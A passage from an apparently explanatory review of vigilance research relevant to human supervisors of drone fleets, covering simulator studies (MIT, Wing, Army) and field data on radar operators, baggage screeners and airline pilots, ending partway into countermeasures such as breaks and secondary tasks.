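The students' work with tank photographs was mostly like judging alerts. Each image appeared in a queue, so the student knew that it needed a decision and only had to make the right one. Two of their minor tasks were closer to spotting an unannounced anomaly. Students had 10 seconds to click on a red aircraft symbol when one appeared on the map, and 15 seconds to respond when a status light turned yellow or red. However, the published analysis of time on task covers only the two image tasks. The soldiers had to spot changes on a map without being told where to look, so their task is the better match in kind, though not in pace.

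*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes an hour-long simulation that Oregon State University designed with Wing around the company's pilots, software and procedures. The simulated drones themselves needed no attention. The pilots had to notice three crewed aircraft entering the area and one change in the weather, and decide whether to pause operations. This work differs considerably from identifying tanks, and events came far less often, as the table shows. The last two rows use the earlier invented fleet of ten aircraft, with one anomaly per 1,000 aircraft-hours.

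| Setting | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Soldiers' map, fast rate | 3 seconds |
| Soldiers' map, slow rate | 15 seconds |
| Students' simulation, all tasks | 30 seconds |
| Students' simulation, tank photographs | 2 minutes |
| Students' simulation, status lights | 7.5 minutes |
| Simulation with Wing's pilots | 15 minutes |
| Invented fleet, alerts from software | 9 hours |
| Invented fleet, real anomalies | 100 hours |

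The Army study's slow condition, at 4 events a minute, is slow only compared with its fast one. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that events in real operations are often rarer. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review written for Sandia National Laboratories, mentions sentries who stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant, which is about the pace of the invented fleet. Even if soldiers really do worse at 4 events a minute than at 19, those rates are too close together to predict performance at one event in 100 hours.

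The student experiment is more informative about busy supervisors. On a gusty afternoon with many drones in the air, a supervisor might have to judge a doubtful warning every few minutes for two hours. The results suggest that the supervisor's judgment could get worse in the second hour, particularly if the software is often wrong, even though the work never feels hard. They also suggest that supervisors' ratings of how demanding their work is would be a poor measure of whether they are still doing it well.

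On a calm day, the supervisor of the hypothetical fleet would receive about one alert per shift. Judging one alert can't tire anyone, so any decline in vigilance would have to come from waiting. The students and soldiers never waited long enough to show such a decline.

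## Simulated supervision with long idle periods or large fleets

A fleet supervisor can't leave during the long waits between events. Gao points out in *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* that regulations or the limits of automation may require a person to be present even when there is too little work. The closest simulation of such a wait is a four-hour experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Hart (2010) describes in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*.

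### Four hours with four vehicles

Hart tested 39 people, mostly in their twenties, but software failures left usable data from only 30. Each person supervised a simulated boat and three simulated aircraft, one of them armed. The vehicles searched an area for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. Software planned the routes and prompted participants to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants also had to identify targets, approve missile launches, answer chat messages and order searches requested by headquarters. They could order extra searches or revise the plan at any time.

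The mission was deliberately slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only four targets were released, one at the start of each hour. Participants sat in a mock control room in groups of three, each with a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, their phones, a second monitor with internet access, and each other for company. Hart paid them $125 each and offered a $250 gift card for the best score.

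The required work took up an average of 1.87% of the four-hour session, or about four and a half minutes. Participants spent 11.4% of the session working, or about 27 minutes, mostly on tasks they had given themselves. This total was much the same in all three groups, although people who got a prompt every 10 minutes had more required work than the others. Hart concluded that people create work when they don't have enough, which fits the underload theorists' view that a quiet watch doesn't hold attention.

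People who did more work in total tended to find targets and destroy hostile ones sooner, but their vehicles tracked targets for slightly less of the available time. Hart suggested that they were interfering with the automatic planner, which did best when left alone. Causation could also run the other way, since someone whose vehicles have lost a target has a good reason to order more searches. But if Hart is right, a bored fleet supervisor who adjusts routes just to stay awake could make a system that is working well perform worse.

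### Where participants' attention went

Hart filmed the participants and sorted their time into three states of attention. Attention was "directed" when a person watched or used the mission display and did nothing else. It was "divided" when they watched the display while doing something else, such as eating, stretching or talking. It was "distracted" when they paid no attention to the display.

On average, participants spent 34% of the session with directed attention, 22% with divided attention and 44% distracted. Most of the distraction came from phones, books, homework and the internet. One participant slept for nearly half an hour.

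Directed attention fell from the first hour to the second and again to the third, then leveled off. It measures how much people looked, not what they detected, so the drop isn't a vigilance decrement in the usual sense, although Hart treats it as a decline in vigilance. Directed attention was slightly higher in the fourth hour, but the difference from the third wasn't statistically significant. The slight rise might be an end effect like the one in the student experiment, since the timeline on the display turned gray thirty minutes before the end and participants could tell that the session was nearly over.

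Participants' response times might have provided better evidence of a decrement, but the published account doesn't make clear whether they got faster or slower. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), the journal article about the experiment, reports that reaction times "generally decreased across the 4 h", as did the ability to maintain directed attention. Taken literally, this means people got faster, perhaps through practice. But because the sentence pairs the change with a decline in attention, "decreased" may have been a loose way of saying that responses got worse. Hart's results don't resolve this, because they use each person's average reaction time over the whole session.

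The attention figures also depend heavily on who takes part. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues used the same simulator to test timed alerts on nine MIT students, each of whom did two four-hour sessions (*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*). The students were distracted 12% of the time, about a quarter of the figure in Hart's experiment. They were paid more ($400 for the two sessions), and most scored low on a questionnaire about how easily they got bored. But those scores didn't predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score.

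The students' directed attention was lower in their second session. Several said that once they knew the system, they didn't need to watch it as much to feel that they were doing the job. A supervisor who has used the same system for a year might well watch even less, so both experiments may overstate how attentive people would be at work.

### The second-best performer

The best performer, a 19-year-old student, was directed for 75% of the session and distracted for 12%, and scored 0.23 on a scale from 0 (best) to 8. Hart's second-best performer, a 28-year-old man with military experience, scored 0.28. He attracted more interest because he did almost as well while paying much less attention, though the sources disagree about how distracted he was.

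| Source | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Mkrtchyan and colleagues | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| Mastracchio and colleagues | Not given in the abstract | Not given in the abstract | "Almost one-third" |

Mkrtchyan and colleagues cite Hart, so they probably swapped the figures for directed and distracted attention. Hart's figures are more reliable because the table and the written description of this participant agree. The "almost one-third" in the journal article is harder to explain. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives a similar 30%, but for the "next-best performers" as a group. Mastracchio and colleagues also write that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, while Hart's table shows only three. The journal article may be based on revised coding or a different ranking.

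For about two hours of the session, the second-best performer sat with his back to the screen, arguing about politics with a woman in his group, but he turned round to check on his mission about 42 times an hour. She also looked away from the conversation whenever he did, but usually at a project on her own laptop, and she did not finish in the top eight. The third person in the room stayed out of the debate and finished in the top eight.

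Mastracchio and colleagues inferred that people can manage the distraction of a boring job by switching their attention efficiently. MIT News went further and reported that operators performed better with a little distraction. The experiment couldn't show that, because all the operators had the same distractions available.

The results for all 30 participants don't suggest that distraction helped either. Hart divided them into three groups by how well they had destroyed hostile targets. The best group was distracted 41% of the time, the middle group 45% and the worst 56%. People with more directed attention tended to score better, although the correlation was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.056).

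Distracted participants could still score well, however. Two of the top eight performers were distracted for about 70% of the session. Hart says they too switched effectively, but gives a switching rate only for the man in the debate. With 30 participants and only four targets each, some inattentive people would also have done well by luck.

### When looking in now and then is enough

The second-best performer made 42 checks an hour, or one about every 86 seconds on average. The gaps between checks barely affected his score because little in the mission was urgent. The vehicles moved slowly, the software handled the tracking, and a target remained available from its release until the end of the session. The scores compared the time a person took with the time available, so for a target released at the start, a delay of 86 seconds was only 0.6% of the four hours.

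The same habit would be much riskier if events could end before the operator looked. The table shows the chance of catching an event with 42 brief looks an hour, assuming that operators detect every event they look at.

| Time in which the supervisor can still act | Looks evenly spaced | Looks at random times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12% | 11% |
| 30 seconds | 35% | 30% |
| 2 minutes | 100% | 75% |
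| 10 minutes | 100% | 99.9% |

Regular looks catch events sooner on average than irregular ones because an event is more likely to begin in a long gap between looks than in a short one. The average delay before someone sees an event is 43 seconds if the looks are evenly spaced and 86 seconds if they come at random. People who look up when a conversation pauses are unlikely to do so at regular intervals.

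A supervisor who switched like this would probably catch a battery that was draining slightly too fast. But a delivery drone flying at 33 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in 86 seconds, so it could be well outside its permitted area before the supervisor looked. The paper's inference therefore holds for slow problems, but for urgent ones only if an alert reliably draws the supervisor's attention back.

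The calculation is optimistic even for slow problems, because it assumes that the supervisor recognizes an anomaly at a glance. Someone who has spent the last minute arguing about politics may not remember the earlier battery reading needed to spot one.

### Did low workload bring out the best and the worst?

Hart also compared the four-hour results with an earlier experiment on the same simulator, in which sessions lasted ten minutes and participants were busy for 30% to 70% of the time. The quiet four-hour sessions produced both the best and the worst scores. According to the Yerkes–Dodson law, people perform best at a moderate level of demand. Hart took the comparison as evidence against applying the law to the supervision of unmanned vehicles.

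The difference may simply reflect the number of hostile targets, which was two in the quiet mission and five in the busy one. Suppose everyone had the same 60% chance of destroying each target.

| | Destroy all | Destroy none |
|---|---|---|
| Two hostile targets | 36% | 16% |
| Five hostile targets | 8% | 1% |

Perfect and zero scores are more common when there are fewer targets. In the quiet experiment, which had two targets, more than a third of participants destroyed both, and 5 of the 30 destroyed neither. These results are close to the figures in the first row, which assume no differences in skill or attention. In the busy experiment, which had five targets, nobody destroyed them all, and the worst performers destroyed one.

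The same problem would arise in a real fleet. If each supervisor encounters two anomalies a year, some will have perfect records and others will have missed everything, and an employer could easily mistake this for a difference in ability.

### Delivery pilots with 76 drones in the air

Hart's participants had few vehicles and long waits. Adams and colleagues instead worked with Wing to test whether more aircraft make the job harder. The common belief that people perform worse as they become responsible for more machines was developed in the early 2010s for ground robots. Adams and colleagues suspected that it no longer applied to drones that handle most problems themselves.

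Six of Wing's pilots each completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, half of the pilots had about 27 drones in the air and the other half had about 31. In the second, the number averaged 76 across all six pilots. The researchers couldn't find out why this average was about 90 in the first week of testing and 62 in the second. The three simulated crewed aircraft appeared after roughly 12, 30 and 35 minutes, and the weather turned bad after 52.

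The researchers estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, speech and muscle activity, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores below 20 count as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. The average scores were 28.5 and 29.4 with the smaller fleets, and 29.2 with the larger one.

These figures were far below what the team's own computer model had predicted. The standard version of its modeling software adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone, so going from 30 drones to 76 would multiply the monitoring workload by about 2.5. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people can scan many symbols efficiently. They used a logarithmic formula instead:

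w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload from monitoring, a is the workload from a single drone, n is the number of drones, and r sets how quickly workload grows. The researchers set r at 0.5, drawing on earlier work by Adams on military drones and on A-26, a project at ASSURE, the FAA's research center for uncrewed aircraft. With 30 drones, w is 2.70a, and with 76 it is 3.17a, an increase of only 17%. After the researchers added the unexpected events and the questions for the pilots, the model predicted an overall workload of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one. Both predictions are well within the overload range, but the pilots' estimated workload stayed near 29.

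Adams and colleagues write that their results "debunk the traditional theory" about the number of drones. That claim is too strong for an experiment with six pilots, especially since they all supervised the larger fleet second. Several pilots said they hadn't known what to expect in their first session, and they rated their own workload lower in the second. Practice could have hidden some extra workload caused by the larger fleet. A study that gave half the pilots the larger fleet first could separate the effects of practice and fleet size.

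### Why the extra drones added so little work

Nearly half of the pilots' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, were on a map of crewed aircraft in the area. Only 21% were on the display of Wing's drone fleet. When the fleet grew, the crewed-aircraft map's share rose from about 45% to 54%, while the fleet display's share fell slightly.

The pilots' main job was to watch for crewed aircraft that might come too close, and the number of those didn't depend on how many drones Wing was flying. The response didn't depend on it either, because a pilot who saw a serious threat would pause the whole operation, whether 30 drones were in the air or 76. In the terms of the vigilance experiments, adding drones hardly changed the number of items the pilots had to inspect. A supervisor who had to check every drone's battery would have more items to inspect with each drone added.

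The number of drones one person can supervise also depends on how much help each drone needs. If each needs 30 seconds of a person's time every two minutes, one person can handle at most four, with no time left for anything else. If each needs 30 seconds every ten minutes, the maximum is 20. A limit of four drones per person can be right for one system and much too low for another. If the drones need no routine help, as in the Wing simulation, this calculation sets no limit. The limit then depends on whether the supervisor notices the rare problem that software doesn't handle, which workload estimates don't measure.

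The weather change was the closest thing in the experiment to an unannounced anomaly. It appeared without an alarm, as an updated line of aviation code in the corner of one screen. In the version with high winds, the main difference was that "16012KT" became "17022KT", meaning the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22. The researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect an update, but the pilots often took a while to notice it. A few had still not paused operations when the researchers asked them about the system's status nearly six minutes later.

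The delay was probably due more to the display than to the size of the fleet. The weather text received only 3% of the pilots' fixations overall, and nothing about the change would have drawn the attention of a pilot looking elsewhere. Pilots also had to know which part of the code to read and what wind speed was too high.

### Whether either experiment could have detected a decrement

The pilots' late responses to the weather came in the last ten minutes of each session. The events always came in the same order, so the pilots never faced a weather change early in a session. The results therefore can't show whether they were slow because of a vigilance decrement after 52 minutes of watching or because the text was easy to overlook.

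There were also too few events to reliably detect a modest decline. Each kind of event occurred in 12 sessions, two for each pilot. Even if the researchers had used the same kind of event early and late, 12 events at each point would reliably reveal only a drop in detection as large as 85% to about 36%. Hart's experiment had 30 targets per hour across all participants, enough to reveal a drop from 85% to about 53%. A fall of 10 percentage points, the average in Teichner's survey of laboratory studies, would probably have gone unnoticed in both experiments.

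Hart's scores weren't designed to measure how detection changed over time. They combined results from the whole session, and finding a target depended partly on where the participant had sent the vehicles to search. A participant who was fully alert in the fourth hour could still score badly because the vehicles were searching the wrong area.

Pilots in the Wing simulation also had more to do than respond to four events an hour. The researchers interrupted them five times in every ten minutes to ask about their workload or the situation. One question was which aircraft in the outer part of the map was behaving most erratically, which came close to telling pilots to look for the next intruder. Their answers suggested that they understood the situation well, but the questions were not very demanding. When there was no intruder, any aircraft on the map counted as a correct answer to that question,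 and the correct answer to the other two questions was nearly always "no".

The pilots' gaze showed no sign of a decline over the hour. With the larger fleet, they made about as many fixations in the last quiet period as in the first. But their estimated workload fell from one quiet period to the next in every condition. It fell most, from 34 to 25, among the three pilots who started with 31 drones. The pilots may have been getting used to the task or starting to disengage. An hour with an interruption every two minutes is too short and too busy to show which. Hart's participants, who had four hours and far fewer interruptions, were still losing directed attention in the third hour.

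## Studies of working drone crews, radar operators, baggage screeners and pilots

Volunteers in a simulator know that no aircraft will crash and that they can go home after one to four hours. Some researchers doubt that people at work also get worse at detection over time, as these volunteers and people watching a laboratory clock do.

### The case that the decrement is a laboratory product

Mackie objected in 1987 that people in real jobs seldom stare at one display for long. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, cite airline pilots, who must answer radio calls and read checklists while they monitor. Researchers who watched lifeguards and prison guards at work likewise found that other duties often interrupted their scanning. These interruptions can serve as informal breaks. Workers also usually have some of the control that Peter Hancock found missing from laboratory tasks.

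Joel Warm's group replied that automation is making real jobs more like the laboratory task. Fleet supervision is a good example because the software leaves the supervisor few other duties to interrupt the monitoring.

Mackie's objection is strongest for jobs with plenty of interruptions, and Warm's reply for jobs where automation has removed them, so both could be right. Researchers can use field data to test whether detection falls less at work than in the laboratory, but it's harder to show that the workplace causes the difference.

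Few studies have looked for the vigilance decrement in real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the decrement in Medline, a database of medical research, but only four that looked for it in real work. Two were on radar operators, one on baggage screeners and one on breast screening. The count misses at least one other airport study.

### Drone crews and radar operators

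US Air Force Predator crews do the work closest to fleet supervision, since they watch an aircraft from the ground for hours. Thompson and colleagues studied these crews on rotating shifts in 2006 and found that their mood, alertness and performance on cognitive and piloting tests got worse over a shift. The results show that the crews got tired, but not how many events they missed on live missions or whether a break from the screen would have helped as much as sleep. Kelley and colleagues noted in 2020 that drone operators often work eight-hour shifts with few events, and that few studies had established when performance starts to fall in real operations.

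Studies of radar operators provide more direct evidence. *Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau et al., 1995) measured how long operators in North Bay, Ontario, took to notice aircraft on their consoles. NORAD is the joint air-defense command of the United States and Canada, and the operators had to identify every aircraft entering Canadian airspace. A decrement occurred, but it was weaker than in laboratory studies. It was strongest on the midnight shift, and detection times also varied with the geographic area an operator covered.

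The midnight result complicates the dispute because lost sleep makes the decrement worse in the laboratory. An operator might keep up well during a day shift but slow down during the same watch at night. Researchers who tested only rested people in daytime could then wrongly conclude that real watchkeepers are immune to the decrement.

Other radar results are mixed. According to the breast-screening paper, an early report found a decrement after 30 minutes in operators looking for submarines and after 45 minutes in operators looking for aircraft, but it gave few details of its methods and no sample size. The paper also describes a study that mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic and found no decrement among 16 operators. The paper counts only these two radar studies, so it either omits Pigeau's experiment or describes the results differently from Pigeau's own abstract.

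In *Assessing Signal Detection Performance Under Operational Fatigue in Air Traffic Controllers*, 17 working controllers took a three-minute alertness test. They became slower and had more lapses as their shifts went on, but they seldom failed to respond altogether. Some were already impaired before the shift began, probably because they hadn't caught up on sleep. The test can detect fatigue, but it doesn't measure what a controller would miss on the radar, so tests like this are a poor substitute for detection data.

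### Baggage screeners

Airports have much better data because many use threat image projection, software that inserts artificial threats into X-ray images of real bags. The software records whether the screener caught each one, which gives a hit rate from ordinary working days.

Meuter and Lacherez used such records in 2016 to follow screeners for up to 30 minutes. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the results. The hit rate, or share of threats detected, held steady when screeners inspected images slowly. When they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

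Buser's team then ran a four-month trial at an international airport. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, but the aviation authorities let 22 screeners continue for up to an hour, while another 19 kept to 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and together they inspected 436,512 images.

The hit rate was 85.5% in the group with long sessions and 85.7% in the group with short ones. Within the long sessions, it fell with time on task only when the load was high. Screeners also spent slightly less time on each image and sent slightly fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. This looks like the stricter criterion seen in laboratory studies, but the airport didn't record which searches were false alarms, so a loss of sensitivity is also possible.

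The data probably overstate performance in long sessions slightly, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. The average session lasted only 35 minutes, and in 129 of the 436 sessions where screeners gave a reason for ending early, they had stopped by choice. The data from minute 50 therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt fresh.

The trial was also too small to rule out a slight decline at normal loads, since its analysis of hits used only 6,332 artificial threats. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had about a hundred times as many, from 1,482 screeners over two years at a European airport. They found a very small decline within ordinary sessions of about 20 minutes, which was steeper at high load. Assuming that the test images came at an even rate, their model implies a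 loss of about one percentage point over 20 minutes at average load, far less than the early loss in Teichner's survey of laboratory studies.

Differences between screeners were far larger than the decline within a session. In the same model, a screener one standard deviation below average catches about 80% of artificial threats, and one a standard deviation above average catches about 92%. An airport would gain more from bringing its weaker screeners up to average than from eliminating the decline.

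### Why screeners decline so little

These results seem to support Mackie, but a laboratory experiment gives reason for doubt. In the experiment, reported in Buser's doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), professional screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour. They became less inclined to report a threat, but their ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones did not decline, even in the group that took no breaks.

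If screeners also do well in the laboratory, the airport can't be the main reason their performance declines so little. The task itself is a more likely reason. Unlike most laboratory signals, a bag stays on the screen until the screener decides (up to 20 seconds in the airport trial), so someone whose attention slips for two seconds can still find a knife.

Latscha's comparison of two workplaces supports the same conclusion. Some screening sessions took place beside the noisy checkpoint, with impatient passengers in view, and others in a quiet remote room. The hit rate fell about equally fast in both places, but it was higher in the quiet room throughout. This suggests that the livelier setting did not protect screeners from the decrement.

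The steeper fall at high load is evidence against underload as the cause, at least for screeners. Depletion fits it better, but Buser and colleagues thought depletion could not explain why screeners got faster. They preferred Rubinstein's theory that people save mental effort by searching more quickly and so report fewer threats.

None of this research tests what happens when almost nothing occurs. In the long sessions of Buser's trial, screeners on average inspected about seven images a minute, saw an artificial threat about every six minutes, and sent about one bag in nine for a search. Even a slow airport session is very busy compared with monitoring a reliable drone fleet. The average pace in Buser's trial was also above the 5.4 images a minute that counted as high load in Meuter and Lacherez's study, so "high load" has no fixed meaning that could be applied to drone operators.

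### Airline pilots

To study what people do when they are supposed to be monitoring, Casner and Schooler put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full-motion simulator. Another pilot flew the aircraft while the participant monitored. The participant's duties included calling out when the aircraft neared or left an assigned altitude, which is routine on every airline flight. Each participant monitored two arrivals and one approach, which averaged about 16.5 minutes each. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the participant was thinking about the flight or something else.

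The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%, and only one pilot made every callout. They missed about as many at the start of a flight segment as at the end, so Casner and Schooler attributed none of the misses to depletion.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. With only about 48 callouts at each of the three points in a segment, the study would reliably detect only a very large drop, such as one from 80% to about 53%. The segments were also short, although long enough for much of the early loss seen in laboratories to appear.

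The evidence on distraction is more convincing. Pilots who were talking or operating the aircraft's systems when a callout was due made it only 42% of the time, compared with 82% for pilots who were just monitoring. Mackie saw interruptions as a difference between real jobs and the laboratory. They may prevent a decrement, but they also cause misses. Pilots didn't appear to try to avoid other work when a callout was near, perhaps because much of it came from air traffic control or the other pilot and couldn't wait.

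Pilots also reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 36% of their answers. The share was 10% when they were busy with another task and 43% when they weren't. They were at least as likely to be thinking of something else at the start of a segment as later in it. Casner and Schooler suggested that experienced pilots already know how seldom they are needed, while laboratory volunteers have to learn it. An experienced fleet supervisor might likewise start a shift as inattentive as a novice would be after an hour.

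How much harm the wandering did is less clear. During arrivals, when pilots nearly always had a callout pending, those who reported off-task thoughts at the next question had made 68% of their callouts, compared with 91% for those who were thinking about the flight. During approaches, off-task pilots made more of their callouts than the others did (92% versus 70%). Casner and Schooler explained that approaches have more gaps between callouts and that pilots tended to save their daydreaming for them.

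However, pilots had off-task thoughts in the gaps between callouts only modestly more often than chance would predict. During approaches, 84% of these thoughts (32 of 38) fell in a gap, compared with the 74% expected from random daydreaming, since 81 of the 110 questions fell in a gap. Casner and Schooler also linked off-task thoughts to 14 of the 35 misses, but about 12 or 13 would have coincided with such thoughts by chance, because pilots were off task in 36% of their answers. Talking or operating equipment coincided with 15 misses, more than twice as many as expected by chance.

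The pilot's role also affected attention. When the automation was doing most of the flying, participants reported off-task thoughts 41% of the time as the monitoring pilot but only 21% as the pilot in charge of flying, although they spent similar amounts of time on other activities in both roles. People may pay more attention when they feel responsible for the aircraft. If so, a supervisor monitoring ten aircraft may be prone to off-task thoughts because they fly none of them.

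Calling out an altitude is more like a routine check than like spotting a problem without warning. Experts who miss a quarter of such checks could well do worse with faults they don't expect, although a fault may also be easier to notice than an altimeter passing a certain number.

### How these jobs compare with fleet supervision

The table compares the occupations with the hypothetical fleet of ten aircraft described earlier. The NORAD figures come from *Waking up with a fresh perspective* (Riendeau, 2019), which describes crews at North Bay working two 12-hour days and then two 12-hour nights. The crews tracked more than 200,000 flights a year, or about 23 an hour. Each crew shares that work, so individual operators have longer gaps between aircraft.

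| Job | Average time between signals | Length of watch or shift | Feedback on misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator crew | Varies by mission, often long | Often 8 hours | Little, unless the miss has visible consequences |
| NORAD operator | Under 3 minutes for the whole crew | 12-hour shift | An aircraft first noticed deep inside the sector reveals a late detection |
| Baggage screener | About 6 minutes, counting artificial threats | Usually 20 minutes, up to 60 in the trial | Immediate for artificial threats, rare for real ones |
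| Monitoring airline pilot | About 5 minutes, counting altitude callouts | About 16 minutes per simulated segment | The other pilot would normally speak up, but not in the experiment |
| Supervisor of ten drones | 9 hours for alerts, 100 hours for real anomalies | 8 hours | Little, unless someone checks the flight logs |

A screener in Buser's trial saw about nine artificial threats in an hour. The supervisor would need about 900 hours, or half a working year, to see nine real anomalies. Screeners also learn immediately whether they caught each artificial threat, so they are regularly reminded what a threat looks like and can tell how well they are doing. Their small decline is therefore not a safe estimate of supervisors' decline.

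The radar operators' displays resemble a supervisor's more closely, because they watch a map for aircraft symbols that stay in view. Their results suggest that a supervisor would notice some anomalies late, especially at night. But a supervisor may go weeks without a fault, while a radar operator expects another aircraft within minutes. Predator crews have waits closest to a supervisor's, but there is almost no research on how their detection changes during a mission.

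The field studies support a decrement that is real but often smaller than in the laboratory. However, they come from jobs that keep people busy, and Warm's prediction was about jobs with little to do, so the dispute between Mackie and Warm's group remains open for fleets.

### What accident reports can establish

Accident investigators often find that someone was not paying attention. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2014 investigation in which the journalist Craig Whitlock examined more than 400 US military drone mishaps since 2001 and named "inattention" as one of the main contributors. They also cite Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, who linked drone accidents to vigilance decrements and to the lack of physical cues, such as vibration, that a pilot on board would feel.

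Accident reports establish that missed information can contribute to the loss of an aircraft, which no simulation can prove, and they can show which displays or procedures failed. But an investigator could use "inattention" to describe several different problems. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a faulty indicator light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending into the Florida Everglades. Casner and Schooler compare this with a 2013 crash in San Francisco, where none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had slowed to an unsafe speed. The Eastern crew was busy with something else, which is not a vigilance decrement, and the San Francisco pilots' oversight doesn't show how their attention had changed over the flight.

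A report is evidence of a decrement only if it gives the time since the person's last break, not just since the start of the shift. Even accurate times would not be enough to calculate a hit rate. Suppose a military unit records 10 inattention mishaps in the first half of its shifts and 20 in the second. The table shows how different assumptions change what those numbers mean.

| Anomalies in first half, second half | Share of misses that end in a mishap | Hit rate in first half | Hit rate in second half |
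|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | All | 90% | 80% |
| 1,000, 1,000 | All | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000, 1,000 | One in five | 95% | 90% |
| 100, 200 | All | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, vigilance does not decline, but the second half of the shift has more anomalies, perhaps because more aircraft are landing. Mishap records can't show which row is right because they leave out the anomalies that crews caught and the misses that did no harm. Investigators also know what the crew should have noticed, which can make a faint warning seem obvious.

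No published incident data from civil drone-delivery operations appear to show how well supervisors detect problems at different points in a shift. A company's low accident rate can't replace this information, because a flight still counts as a success if a supervisor overlooks a weakening battery and the drone lands with charge to spare.

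## Breaks, task rotation, secondary tasks and duty limits

A fleet operator can decide how long each supervisor watches and what else they do while watching. Breaks have been studied longer than any other countermeasure, although most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks with far more signals than a fleet would produce.

### Rests, pauses and a telephone call

Mackworth's half-hour breaks fully restored detection on the clock test. According to *The vigilance decrement*, a telephone call during the watch could also reduce or eliminate the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The call's effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention runs out over half an hour and needs a long rest to recover. But the call may have worked because nothing else interesting happened in the session, and a supervisor who got one every half hour would probably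 soon take little notice.

Two experiments from 1958 tested other interruptions. Jenkins had people watch for double steps of a clock hand while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked without interruption caught fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the flashes as time went on. Both changes were much smaller in a group that stopped for 30 seconds every five minutes. McCormack found that response times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes shortened them again, and a longer interruption shortened them more.

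Neither experiment shows how long the benefit of a single break lasts. In Jenkins's experiment, the benefit had to last only five minutes, until the next pause. McCormack's interruption came near the end of the watch, which left little time to observe its effect.

The Army drone simulation gives rough evidence of the effect of a 15-minute break. Each soldier did two two-hour watches separated by the break, so half of the watches' opening 15-minute blocks came right after it. Response times averaged 1,035 milliseconds in the opening blocks and 1,213 in the next ones. The break therefore seems to have restored much of the soldiers' speed, but some of the gain disappeared within half an hour. This evidence is indirect because Kelley and colleagues didn't report the two watches separately, and the pace of the task also changed after the break.

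It is also unclear why performance recovers after a rest. Broadbent suspected in 1961 that people's criterion changes, not that d′ rises. A more lenient criterion would bring more false alarms as well as more hits. In Jenkins's results, however, people on average caught the most double steps and made the fewest false reports when they were also responding quickly to the light. Greater alertness could explain both improvements, whereas a more lenient criterion could explain only the extra detections. But this was a correlation between measures and did not directly test what the pauses did.

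Breaks can only reverse a decline in performance. In Buser's studies, baggage screeners' performance declined little even over an hour without a break, probably because each bag stays on the screen. Most fleet anomalies also stay in view, so breaks may help supervisors less than they helped Mackworth's participants.

A supervisor following Jenkins's schedule would also look away from the fleet for about a tenth of the watch. With ten delivery drones in the air and a takeoff every 66 seconds, nearly half of the pauses would include a takeoff. Two supervisors at neighboring desks could cover each other's pauses. Each would have twice as many drones to check for about a tenth of the time, but the company would need no extra staff.

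### Rest, other work or another fleet

Employers would rather give supervisors something useful to do than pay them to rest. A supervisor could leave the display to check flight logs, or move to a different fleet and keep monitoring. The main theories differ on whether either would help. If monitoring uses up a limited supply of attention, watching a second fleet should keep draining it, while checking logs might spare some of it. If people stop paying attention because the display has become dull, switching to a second fleet might work almost as well as a rest, at least until that becomes dull too.

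| What the supervisor does | Closest evidence | Does it restore detection? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests for half an hour | Mackworth's clock test | Yes, fully | Probably about as long as at the start of a watch |
| Stops for 30 seconds every five minutes | Jenkins's experiment | It prevents much of the decline | At least until the next pause |
| Briefly does something else | Mackworth's telephone call | Yes, at least partly | Unclear |
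| Switches to another monitoring task | Experiments in which people had several tasks at once | Doubtful | Unclear |

The evidence against switching between monitoring tasks is indirect. Jenkins's uninterrupted group watched both a clock and a light, and got worse at both. The students in the four-aircraft simulation moved between seven kinds of task, yet their accuracy on the tank photographs fell in the second hour. But both groups had all their tasks throughout the session. Someone who stops watching one fleet completely and starts on another might recover more. Kelley and colleagues suggested switching tasks at set intervals, but their experiment didn't test this.

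### A camera to steer and a bright light

Underload theorists recommend giving a bored monitor a second task during the watch. Kelley and colleagues tried this on the second day of their experiment. One group of soldiers had to keep a drone's camera pointed at a target by hand while they watched the map for changes and threats. Another group wore a visor that shone a bright blue-green light for five minutes before the session and again during the break. A control group did the original task with no countermeasure. Two of the groups had only five soldiers each, and the third had ten.

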